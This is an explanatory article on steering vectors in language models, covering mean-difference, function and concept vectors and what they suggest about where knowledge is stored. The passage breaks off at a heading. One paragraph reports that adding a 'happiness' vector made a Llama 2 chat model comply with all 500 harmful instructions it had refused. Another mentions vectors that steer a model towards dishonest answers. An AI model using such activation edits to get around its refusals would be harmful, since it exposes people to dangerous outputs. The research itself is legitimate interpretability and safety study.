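# Narrow and broad steering vectors in language models, and what they show about where knowledge is stored

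## What is a steering vector, and what would it mean for knowledge to be localised?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. This does not change the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, so the model returns to its old behaviour when the vector is removed.

A steering vector can cover a single question, a task such as naming capital cities, a whole subject such as biology, or truth in general. Practitioners want to know which scope works best. The answer may also bear on whether transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, store a given piece of knowledge in one particular place or spread it across the network.

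The present form of the technique dates from 2023. A year earlier, Subramani and colleagues had used gradient descent to search for a vector that made a frozen model write a chosen sentence. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector without searching for it. They ran GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the internal values for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added the result while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The model wrote a declaration of love instead of the insult it had written without the vector. Two months later, in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a wider programme of reading concepts from a model's internal values and using them to control the model. In *Steering Llama 2 via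 Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs. Later papers often cite this paper as Rimsky et al. (2024).

### One prompt through a transformer

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model works in stages to assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. A good model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

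A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in GPT-2-XL. This vector is the starting value of that token's residual stream, a running total to which every later part of the network adds its output. A ten-token prompt therefore has ten residual streams.

The streams pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL, and each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, and each head lets a position take in information from itself and from earlier positions. This matters for the Eiffel Tower prompt because the model makes its prediction from the last position, the one over "of", and the token "of" carries no information about towers. Something has to bring that information across from "Eiffel Tower", and only attention moves anything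 between positions. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a large weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write the two updates as

$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\text{Norm}(h_{1:i}^{(l)})\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\text{Norm}(\tilde h_i^{(l)})\big)$$

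where $i$ counts token positions, $l$ counts layers, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The plus signs are worth noticing. Neither part overwrites the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays available to the layers above unless one of them cancels it. Steering depends on this, because a researcher can add to the stream too.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "of" into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

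The weights are the entries of the model's matrices, and they are the same for every prompt. The activations are the vectors $h$, which the model computes anew each time it runs, and steering changes only these. The prompt does not contain the location of the Eiffel Tower, so the weights must contain it in some form. While the model runs, that fact, or something computed from it, appears in the activations.

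### Computing the vector and adding it

Suppose the aim is to make a model answer honestly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, give the example of the question "Is the sky often blue?", where "Yes" matches the behaviour and "No" does not. The researcher runs the model on the question followed by "Yes", then on the question followed by "No", and each time records the activation at one layer, at the position of the answer. Subtracting the second from the first removes what the two runs have in common, such as everything to do with the sky. What remains is the difference between an honest and a dishonest answer, mixed with incidental matter such as the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". Averaging over many questions, with "Yes" correct in some and "No" in others, washes much of the incidental matter out.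 The result is the mean difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big)$$

Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector uses a single pair of examples ($N = 1$). A steering vector can also be computed from unpaired examples. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) takes the average activation on texts that have the wanted property and subtracts the average on a sample of training text.

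To steer, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ at the chosen place with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and lets the rest of the computation go ahead. The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the property.

Why the mean, of all the ways to combine the differences? Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a short proof. Write $d_i$ for the difference on example $i$ and $\bar d$ for the average of all the $d_i$. The average squared distance between the vector and the differences splits into two terms:

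$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|d_i - v\|^2 = \|\bar d - v\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|d_i - \bar d\|^2$$

Only the first term depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v$ is the mean. The second term measures how much the examples differ, and no single vector can reduce it. For example, if one question needs the shift (2, 0) and another needs (0, 2), the mean is (1, 1), which gives each question half the shift it needs and an equal shift in a direction it does not need. Much of the interest in narrow vectors comes from this second term.

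The proof concerns distances between activations rather than accuracy, so Im and Li's accompanying experiment is stronger evidence. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a 7-billion-weight chat model from Meta, they compared the mean difference with two vectors from principal component analysis (which picks the direction of greatest variation) and one from a trained classifier. The mean difference had the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours tested. For refusal, it reached 90%, compared with 80% for the classifier and 66% for the better of the two principal component vectors.

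Researchers must also choose the layer and token positions at which to add a vector, and their choices vary a good deal. Turner and colleagues add theirs near the start of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the prompt, so that it acts on the text the model generates. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) uses every position, and the mean-centring paper uses only the final one. Researchers usually choose the layer by trying them all. The best one is often somewhere in the middle, but this is only a rule of thumb. When Panickssery and colleagues tested each layer, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect in the 7B model, which has 32 layers, and layers 14 and 15 had the largest effect in the 13B model. A vector for the topic of weddings worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48, where over 90% of the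 steered completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% of the unsteered ones.

The strength, $\alpha$, is harder to choose. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Turner and colleagues mostly used values below 15, and at 100 one of their wedding vectors produced near-gibberish. Im and Li chose among six values from 0.5 to 3 by testing each on held-out questions. These values can't be compared across papers, because some researchers first scale the vector to length one and others use the raw mean difference. They can't be compared across layers either, because Vu and Nguyen found that the length of the activation vectors grows steeply with depth. Adding the same vector may therefore change the activations a lot early in the network but only slightly near the end.

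Averaging shifts that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, which complicates any comparison of narrow and broad vectors. In the toy case above, the mean has length 1.4, while each question's own shift has length 2. At the same $\alpha$, the broad vector therefore shifts the activations less, and it may look worse for that reason alone.

### How wide a vector can be

The narrowest steering vectors are question-specific, computed anew for each input. Zou and colleagues build one, which they call a contrast vector, by running the same input under two opposed prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. A broader vector covers a task, such as giving the capital of whatever country the prompt names. A domain vector is broader still and covers a class of questions or statements that share a subject or a kind of truth. Zou and colleagues computed one from stereotyped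 and anti-stereotyped statements about race. They also looked for the broadest kind, a single direction that separates true from false on any subject. "Narrow" and "broad" are relative terms. A vector for biology is narrow compared with one for truth in general, but broad compared with one for a single question about mitochondria.

A vector's effects can reach well beyond the data used to make it, as the race vector shows. Zou and colleagues made it using only the race portion of StereoSet, a dataset that also covers gender, profession and religion, because that portion was of higher quality. When they subtracted the vector in the middle layers of a Llama 2 chat model, the model also stopped making stereotyped assumptions about gender and occupation. They give an example, a sentence about a nurse, and figures from a related test. Asked to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory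 disease, the 13B model mentioned a female patient 97% of the time and a black female patient 60% of the time. Subtracting the vector lowered these rates to 55% and about 13%. Zou and colleagues conclude that the vector corresponds to "a more unified representation of bias". It is also possible that the race statements differed in something more general than race, which is whether they were stereotypes.

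A happiness vector had even broader effects. Zou and colleagues computed it from short scenarios meant to evoke emotions and added it to the same 13B chat model. Without steering, the model had refused all 500 harmful instructions, but it complied with all of them when the happiness vector was added. It still refused when a sadness vector was added instead. For someone who only wanted a cheerful chatbot, this compliance would be a severe side effect, meaning a change on inputs that the steering was not meant to affect.

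Narrow data can have narrow effects as well. Turner and colleagues computed a wedding vector from the single word "weddings" and a blank. The vector lowered perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text, by 12.5% on sentences from wedding-related web pages and by only 0.6% on unrelated sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text instead lowered perplexity about as much on the related sentences but raised it by 13% on the unrelated ones. The vector also made almost no difference to performance on a benchmark of general factual questions.

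Showing that narrow vectors "work better" requires two measurements, one on the inputs the vector is meant to change and one on the inputs it should leave alone. For the target inputs, Braun and colleagues use the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of the unwanted one, with and without steering. They compute this separately for each input, which matters because the average difference can rise even when steering lowers it for some inputs.

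### Three meanings of "localised"

Saying that a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris "somewhere" can mean at least three different things.

One possibility is that a small set of weights, say part of the MLP matrices in a few layers, holds the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, so that changing only those weights would change where the model places the tower. This is closest to the ordinary sense of "stored", as when a file is stored on a particular part of a disk. Weight editing, which alters a few weights so that the model states a different fact, is the most direct way to investigate this possibility.

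Knowledge could also be localised to a particular layer and token position. For example, the activation at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", partway through the layers, may determine the model's answer. Causal tracing looks for such points by restoring single activations in a corrupted run. Claims of this kind describe the route that information takes during a run, and some are trivially true of every fact, wherever the weights store it. For example, the final-layer activation at "of", the last token of the prompt, must contain whatever makes "Paris" likely, because the unembedding matrix computes the next-token prediction from that activation alone.

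The remaining claim is about directions in activation space. A property is localised along a direction if the activation's component along that direction tracks the property, and if moving the activation along it changes the output accordingly. Steering vectors and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from activations, both concern this kind of localisation. But a direction is not a place in the network. In GPT-2-XL, it is a list of 1,600 coefficients, usually all nonzero, so it involves every coordinate of the residual stream. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the field as studying activity across a population of neurons instead of breaking the network into units. A space of 1,600 dimensions also has room for far more than 1,600 directions that are almost perpendicular to one another.

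One of these claims can be true while another is false. A fact might have its own distinct direction at one layer even though weights in thirty layers helped to produce it. Or one matrix might hold a thousand facts whose directions overlap so much that no vector can change one without disturbing the rest. In any of the three senses, knowledge is distributed rather than localised when it is spread over many parts and no single part is necessary or sufficient.

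Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment: correlation, manipulation, necessity and sufficiency. In a correlation experiment, researchers check whether a pattern of activity accompanies a concept. In a manipulation experiment, such as steering, they boost or suppress the pattern and observe the output. To test necessity, they remove the pattern and check whether performance drops. To test sufficiency, they remove the concept completely, restore only the pattern and check whether performance recovers. Steering includes neither of these last two tests, so its success doesn't show whether the pattern is necessary or sufficient. Zou and colleagues rely mostly on correlation and manipulation in their paper.

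### What steering can test

A steering vector is added at one layer, and the later layers run as usual. If adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector turns an insult into affection, the later layers must respond to that direction. Turner and colleagues therefore claim that steering vectors establish causality, though only "in the limited set of contexts examined". A probe can't establish causality, because it may pick up a property that is present in the activations but that the model never uses.

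The evidence about weights is much less direct. In one demonstration, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and added ten times the difference at layer 24. GPT-2-XL had continued the prompt "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" by mentioning the Place de la Concorde in Paris, but with the vector added it mentioned the Vatican. The weights behind the first answer had not changed, and without the vector they would have led to Paris again, so the vector did not change the stored fact.

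Steering can still give hints about weights if researchers vary the layer the vector comes from. Turner and colleagues made completions abusive by taking an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector from layer 20 and adding it at the same layer. The difference between the two words' embeddings, which no layer had yet processed, had little or no effect when added at layer 20. A difference taken just before layer 2 worked better, but inconsistently. They infer that the weights in the first twenty layers do most of the computation that makes the vector effective. They also note that activations in the earliest layers are much smaller in magnitude, so the early vectors were weaker, which may partly explain the result. Even if the inference is right, it only narrows the location to twenty layers of weights.

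Suppose that steering vectors built for a single question, task or domain work better than one built to cover everything, changing the intended answers more reliably and disturbing other behaviour less. Many people find it natural to infer that the knowledge behind each question, task or domain is stored in its own place. They reason that if the model kept all its knowledge in one shared form, a single broad vector should reach all of it equally well.

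To conclude that knowledge is localised from the fact that narrow steering vectors outperform broad ones, we need two assumptions. The first is that the advantage comes from the model using separate directions for separate pieces of knowledge, rather than from cleaner data or a better-chosen steering strength. The second is that separate directions in the activations reflect separate locations in the weights. Steering experiments can help test the first assumption if they compare narrow and broad vectors on equal terms, but testing the second requires evidence about the weights themselves.

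## When does one averaged vector work across many inputs?

A mean-difference vector shifts every input's activations in the same direction by the same amount. This works well only to the extent that the inputs' individual activation differences are similar. A toy example with two coordinates shows what happens when they aren't.

Suppose that on one question, the activation for the wanted answer minus the activation for the unwanted answer is (3, 4), and on another question it is (3, −4). The average is (3, 0). The 3 that both questions share survives whole, while the 4 and the −4 cancel. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

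$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) have an average of (3, 0), whose cosine with each difference is 0.6. If the shared part is smaller, so that the differences are (1, 4) and (1, −4), the average is (1, 0) and its cosine with each difference is only about 0.24.

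Raising the steering strength doesn't fix this. The differences in the second pair are each about 4.1 long, so without steering, each activation is about 4.1 units from its target. Adding (1, 0) leaves it 4 units away. Adding (4, 0), which is about as long as the differences, moves it farther away, to 5 units.

The cancellation is useful if the second coordinate records whether the wanted answer was option A or option B. It does harm if the coordinate is part of how the model represents the behaviour on a particular question, because the average then lacks part of the shift needed for that question.

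### Some inputs move the wrong way

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects, which can hide how much the effect varies between inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine systematically what one averaged vector does to each input. They used 40 datasets, most of them machine-written multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions, personality and attitude to risk. For each dataset, they computed one mean difference from 40% of the questions and tested it on a separate half. They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the logit difference between the wanted and unwanted answers, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the wanted answer.

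Steerability varied widely between and within datasets. Every dataset had some inputs with a negative slope, and in several datasets these made up almost half. In some of the worst cases, the inputs formed two clusters, with one moving in the intended direction and the other in the opposite direction. The vector looked weak on average in these cases because its sizeable effects partly cancelled.

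The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the poor results. The researchers steered each model at one fixed layer, 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, a larger model from Alibaba. When they repeated the layer search on the datasets where steering worked worst, the best layer was almost always the one they had already chosen.

The format of the questions explains part of the problem. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B was the wanted answer, so the letters should have cancelled in the average. In many datasets, the vector still worked much better when the wanted answer was one letter rather than the other. It favoured B in a dataset about accepting neutral changes to one's goals and A in one about a model's self-awareness. "Yes" and "No" produced a similar bias.

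If the layers after a fixed vector were linear, the vector would raise A's score relative to B's by the same amount on every question. This would help when A was the wanted answer and do equal harm when B was. Steering can work on such questions only because the later layers combine the vector with the prompt's information about the two options. Balanced training data can remove the letters from the vector, but it can't make the later layers respond equally well whether the wanted answer is A or B. In many datasets, though, most of the variation in steering's effect was unrelated to letters or to "Yes" and "No", and Tan and colleagues could not explain it.

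They did find that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models' orderings of the datasets by steerability. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Vectors also carried over fairly well to new prompts, such as ones with an added instruction to show or suppress the behaviour. The rank correlation between steerability with the original prompts and with the changed ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although steering was weaker on average after the change. Transfer was somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved alike, which is a drawback when the goal is to make a model do something it normally doesn't.

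### Agreement between the differences

To find out what sets a steerable dataset apart, Braun and colleagues studied 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind, using Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), describes the work at greater length and became public in February 2026.

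The researchers first varied the prompts used to collect the activations. One dataset includes a question about whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The researchers can fill in one of the two answers and record the activation there, as Panickssery and colleagues did. They can also add five worked examples or put an instruction before the question that encourages or discourages short-sighted choices. The seven prompt types are all the combinations of one or more of these three ingredients.

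On average across the datasets, every prompt type produced a vector that pushed the model the right way, and none was clearly the best. But each vector pushed the model the wrong way on many test inputs, from 29% to 43% depending on the prompt type. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. On the six most steerable datasets, it was 9.5% to 22.5%, and the logit difference rose by a mean of 2.12 to 3.15, which multiplies the odds of the wanted answer over the unwanted one by about 8 to 23. On the six least steerable datasets, around half of the inputs moved the wrong way, and the mean effect was negative for some prompt types.

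The vectors themselves were surprisingly different. Two vectors built from the same questions with different prompts had a cosine similarity between 0.07 and 0.86. Prompt types that shared a filled-in answer and at least one other ingredient gave more similar vectors, with cosines from 0.61 to 0.86. Braun suggests that some of the values are low because the model is predicting the token after the answer when the prompt has a filled-in answer, and the answer itself when it doesn't. Even so, nearly perpendicular vectors steer towards short-sightedness about equally well, which makes it hard to speak of a single direction for it.

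Two vectors for the same behaviour can have similar average effects but work on different questions. In this comparison, datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, and the correlation across datasets was above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative.

To find out why some datasets steer well, Braun and colleagues measured directional agreement, the average cosine between a dataset's individual differences and its steering vector:

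$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(d_i, v)$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference on question $i$ and $v$ is the mean of all the differences. In the toy example, $A$ is 0.6 for the first pair and about 0.24 for the second. Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, many of the differences were nearly perpendicular to $v$.

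Cancellation also shortens the vector. The average length of the differences divided by the length of their mean is 1 if they all point the same way and larger if they don't. This ratio is about 1.7 for the first toy pair and 4.1 for the second. Braun found values centred near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. These figures roughly indicate how much agreement a usable vector needs. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, the ratio is exactly $1/A$, because the average of $d_i\cdot v$ equals $v\cdot v$. Ratios of 2 and 4 then correspond to agreements of 0.5 and 0.25. Real differences vary in length, but within each dataset they cluster around a typical value, so the conversion shouldn't be far off.

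Most of these experiments used the raw mean difference at a strength of 1, so the smaller effect in datasets with low agreement is partly due to their shorter vectors. The share of inputs that move the wrong way is better evidence, since shortening a vector would not normally reverse its effect.

The other predictor is how well the activations for wanted and unwanted answers separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues projected both groups onto the line through their two means and computed

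$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

which is the distance between the group means divided by the typical spread within a group. In steerable datasets the two groups stood clear of each other, and in the least steerable ones they overlapped. A fixed push can carry most of one group across a clear gap. If the groups overlap, the same push takes some activations too far and others not far enough.

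Braun also trained two classifiers to find directions that better separate the groups of activations, and the groups overlapped little or not at all along these directions, even in the least steerable datasets. But Braun fit the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each and measured separation on those same activations. With so many more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The result is therefore weak evidence that a good direction existed and averaging missed it. Separation on new questions would be much more informative.

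Directional agreement is an imperfect predictor of steering success. Braun notes that the link is a correlation, and that both may result from the model having one coherent representation of the behaviour. In the prompt experiment, adding an instruction made the individual differences agree much more, but the resulting vectors steered no better. With instructions, ten pairs were enough to get very close to the final vector, while prompts with only a filled-in answer needed about 100 pairs to reach a cosine of 0.9 with it on most datasets. Every pair in a dataset with instructions contains the same two opposed instructions, so the differences share whatever distinguishes one instruction from the other, whether or not it has much to do with the behaviour. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing datasets with the same kind of prompt than for comparing kinds of prompt. Separation also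 has a mixed record as a predictor, since Bas and Novak found that it did not predict steering success for their vectors.

### One vector for a whole concept

Results for broad steering are much more favourable in research on concept vectors. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) found one direction per layer for a concept such as Shakespearean English or dishonesty, then added it at every layer and every token position. They developed this work further in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026, where they built vectors for 512 concepts covering fears, kinds of expert, moods, places and personas. Each vector is narrow in that it represents a single concept, but broad in its inputs because the researchers add it whatever the user asks.

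The method replaces averaging with a recursive feature machine. This starts with a nonlinear predictor $f$, which the researchers train to tell from an activation $h$ whether the prompt contains the concept. For each training example they compute the gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$, the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the prediction fastest. They then average the product of each gradient with itself:

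$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

The predictor's output for a new activation depends on how far that activation is from the training examples. The researchers use $M$ to redefine that distance, giving more weight to the directions that mattered most in the first round, and then train the predictor again. After several rounds, they use the top eigenvector of $M$ as the concept vector. This is the direction along which the predictions change most.

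Opposite gradients do not cancel in this calculation, because multiplying each one by itself removes its sign. The eigenvector has no sign of its own for the same reason, so the researcher picks the sign that makes the projections correlate positively with the labels, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains. The resulting vector is still the same for every input.

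An experiment on detecting hallucinations (false or made-up statements) suggests that the method used to learn a direction can help it carry over to new material. Beaglehole and colleagues learned directions from question-answering examples, using Llama 3.1 8B, and applied them to a more general set of hallucinations. On the original task, the best single layer gave an accuracy of 91.6% with the recursive feature machine, 92.0% with linear regression and 92.8% with logistic regression. On the general set, the recursive feature machine reached 82.0%, linear regression 78.6% and logistic regression 71.0%. Logistic regression was therefore the most accurate of the three on the original task but lost the most accuracy on the general set. However, Zou and colleagues' method, which relies on principal components, reached 77.3% on the original task and 80.1% on the general set, so a direction can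 transfer well without a nonlinear predictor. These results are about reading a concept from activations, and a direction that is good for reading may not be good for steering.

The steering results cover a wide range of inputs. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of a "conspiracy theorist" vector, which the researchers would build from 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. When they strengthened the concept, a model explained the origins of the Apollo 17 "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. Beaglehole and colleagues report in *Science* that a concept vector built in one human language also steers text in another. They could also add vectors together to steer towards several concepts at once, such as dishonest answers in Shakespearean English.

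Differences between the tests probably explain much of why one vector does so well here and so badly on some of Tan and colleagues' datasets. A conspiratorial tone suits an answer about photography as well as one about medicine, so the required shift should be much the same for both. In the multiple-choice tests, the model has to work out which option expresses the behaviour and then favour that option's letter, which changes from question to question. A vector can succeed at changing the tone without being precise enough for the multiple-choice tests.

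The models also differ. Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer and larger models were more steerable, whereas all of Braun's main results come from a single 7-billion-weight model released in 2023. This finding is compatible with Tan and colleagues' view that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Their rank correlations show that different models find the same datasets easy or hard to steer, but don't show whether one model is more steerable than another overall. Some of the unreliability in the older tests may therefore fade as models grow. A higher average wouldn't be enough to show this, though, because many inputs could still move the wrong way. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* lists adapting the method to specific inputs, which would make steering narrower, among the researchers' next steps.

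### What low agreement can mean

When a vector fails on many inputs and its training differences point in different directions, the cause could be in the model or in the data. In the thesis, Braun favours the model, arguing that some behaviours are represented nonlinearly, so no fixed vector can match them, and that better training data cannot solve the problem. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because all seven prompt types used the same underlying questions. The experiment compared ways of presenting those questions but did not test the effect of their quality. In the shorter paper, Braun and colleagues accept that the training examples may be at fault, and Tan and colleagues also list small or poor datasets among the possible explanations.

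The first toy pair, (3, 4) and (3, −4), could arise in at least three situations. In one, the dataset mixes two behaviours that the model represents with separate directions. For example, a dataset on "power-seeking" might mix questions about money with questions about political influence. Splitting the data would then give two narrower vectors, each of which would fit its own questions exactly.

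If the representation is curved instead, the direction of the shift from the unwanted answer to the wanted one would change gradually across questions, and the two differences would be samples from a continuous range. Each further split of the data would improve the fit a little, but only a question-specific vector would fit exactly. A fixed vector could still work well within a small region of activation space, because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

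Or both questions may need the same shift, (3, 0), and the 4 and the −4 may be noise from their wording or answer format. The average would then be the best vector available, because a vector built from either question alone would include the noise. Such noise can't fully explain the poor steering in the worst datasets, since it should average out with enough examples, and Braun's vectors had mostly stopped changing by 150 pairs. Faulty questions are harder to rule out. If a test question has its wanted and unwanted answers swapped, steering that works as intended will count as a failure.

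A narrow vector would work better than the broad one in the first two situations and worse in the third. But all three have the same average, (3, 0), and the same directional agreement, 0.6, so averaging alone is not enough to distinguish them.

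## How precise is a vector built for a single task?

Naming capital cities is a good test of a steering vector's precision because every country needs a different answer. A vector that simply pushes a model towards "Paris" will help it answer for France but make it less accurate for Japan. If one fixed vector makes a model give the right capital for many countries, it must do more than favour particular words.

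In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues built vectors of this kind for over 40 tasks, including giving antonyms, forming plurals and translating English into French. They started from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt. Given "Spain: Madrid, Peru: Lima, Japan:", a good model continues with "Tokyo", although nothing in the prompt names the task. By the final position, the activations must carry some information about what to do with "Japan", which the researchers set out to extract.

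### From worked examples to a function vector

The simplest approach is to average the residual stream at the last token over many such prompts and add the average to a prompt without examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that vectors taken from the residual stream this way are known as task vectors. For antonyms, adding the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, gave 24.3% correct answers. But the average contains everything present at that position, whether or not it relates to the task.

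Todd and colleagues therefore looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the last token. They first ran the model on prompts with correct examples and recorded each head's average output at that token, $\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$, for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on task $t$. Then they shuffled the answers, as in "Spain: Lima, Peru: Madrid, Japan:". A shuffled prompt has the same format and sort of words, but its examples no longer show a consistent relation, so the model is less likely to answer correctly.

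While the model processed a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced the output of one head with that head's average from the correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. They repeated this for every head, averaged the scores over many prompts and all tasks, and kept the heads with the highest averages, which in GPT-J meant 10 out of 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

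$$v_t=\sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal A}\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

Unlike a mean difference, this vector involves no subtraction. The choice of heads does the work of leaving out incidental matter.

Adding the function vector at the last token, about a third of the way up the network, raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. Adding the plain average of the residual stream at the same depth gave only 9.5%. In the much larger Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only inputs that the model answered correctly when given ten worked examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Accuracy also varied by task and was 83% for capitals but only 20% for the past tense.

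The vector for capitals is the same whether the prompt names Japan or Peru, so it can't contain the fact that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. It triggers the operation ("give the capital"), and the fact has to come from the model itself. When Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the opening "When you think of Netherlands,", the model continued with tulips and windmills, but with the vector added it continued with Amsterdam instead. The vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, as expected if the layers after that point have to carry out the operation.

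The vector may instead just make all capitals more likely, while the prompt determines which one is most likely. When the researchers passed the vector directly through the unembedding matrix, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. To test this explanation, they built a replacement vector that matched only the function vector's top 100 tokens. It scored 58% on capitals, so favouring a list of capitals explains much of the effect on that task. But on antonyms the replacement scored only 5%, compared with 48% for the real vector.

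Researchers can also build vectors for some new operations by adding and subtracting existing ones. Todd and colleagues added the vector for "copy the last item" to the vector for "give the capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The result should be a vector for "give the capital of the last item", which for the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" is Paris. In GPT-J, this combined vector produced the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted directly for that task and 32% for ten worked examples. When the task was to translate the last item into French, the same arithmetic produced the right answer only 6% of the time.

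All these task-specific vectors come from the same ten heads. The selection favours shared heads because it averages each head's score over all tasks, but the vectors would not work on so many tasks if each task relied on its own heads. Separate directions in the activations can therefore originate in the same small part of the network, though this evidence concerns the instructions for a task and not the facts that the task draws on.

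### Precise answers and changes of manner

Some tasks, such as making a rude sentence polite, have many right answers. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested function vectors on six tasks, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Four tasks required a precise output: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capital letters. The other two required a change of manner, which meant removing toxicity from a sentence in one and giving a negative sentence a positive continuation in the other.

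Researchers compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which they compute from the differences in activations between contrasting examples of a behaviour. They add in-context vectors at every layer, without selecting particular attention heads.

Function vectors did much better than in-context vectors on all four precise tasks but worse on both changes of manner, and the function vector for positive sentiment pushed the model in the wrong direction. Function vectors did worse on manner partly because of where the researchers added them. Moving the vector from a third of the way up the network to a middle layer improved average performance on the two changes of manner by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21.36%. Every such change lowered accuracy on the precise tasks.

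For each task, Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the in-context vectors and the number of examples used to build them, but they did no such tuning for function vectors. This makes the function vectors' better results on precise tasks more convincing and their worse results on changes of manner less convincing. The effects of in-context vectors were also less predictable, varying greatly with the choice of examples, and at high strengths the vectors made the text degenerate.

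Brumley and colleagues explain the split with the heads' causal scores. The top 20 heads had a large total effect on the capitals task and a small one on detoxification, and function vectors worked better on tasks where this total was larger. They suggest that a handful of heads can carry a precise function but not a broad behaviour. However, the score measures the probability of one correct next token, which suits an answer like "Tokyo" better than a polite paraphrase, so the procedure may overlook the heads that affect how something is said.

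In this experiment, researchers built both kinds of vector from demonstrations of one task, so the number of tasks or subjects in the data can't explain the vectors' different strengths.

### New wordings of the same task

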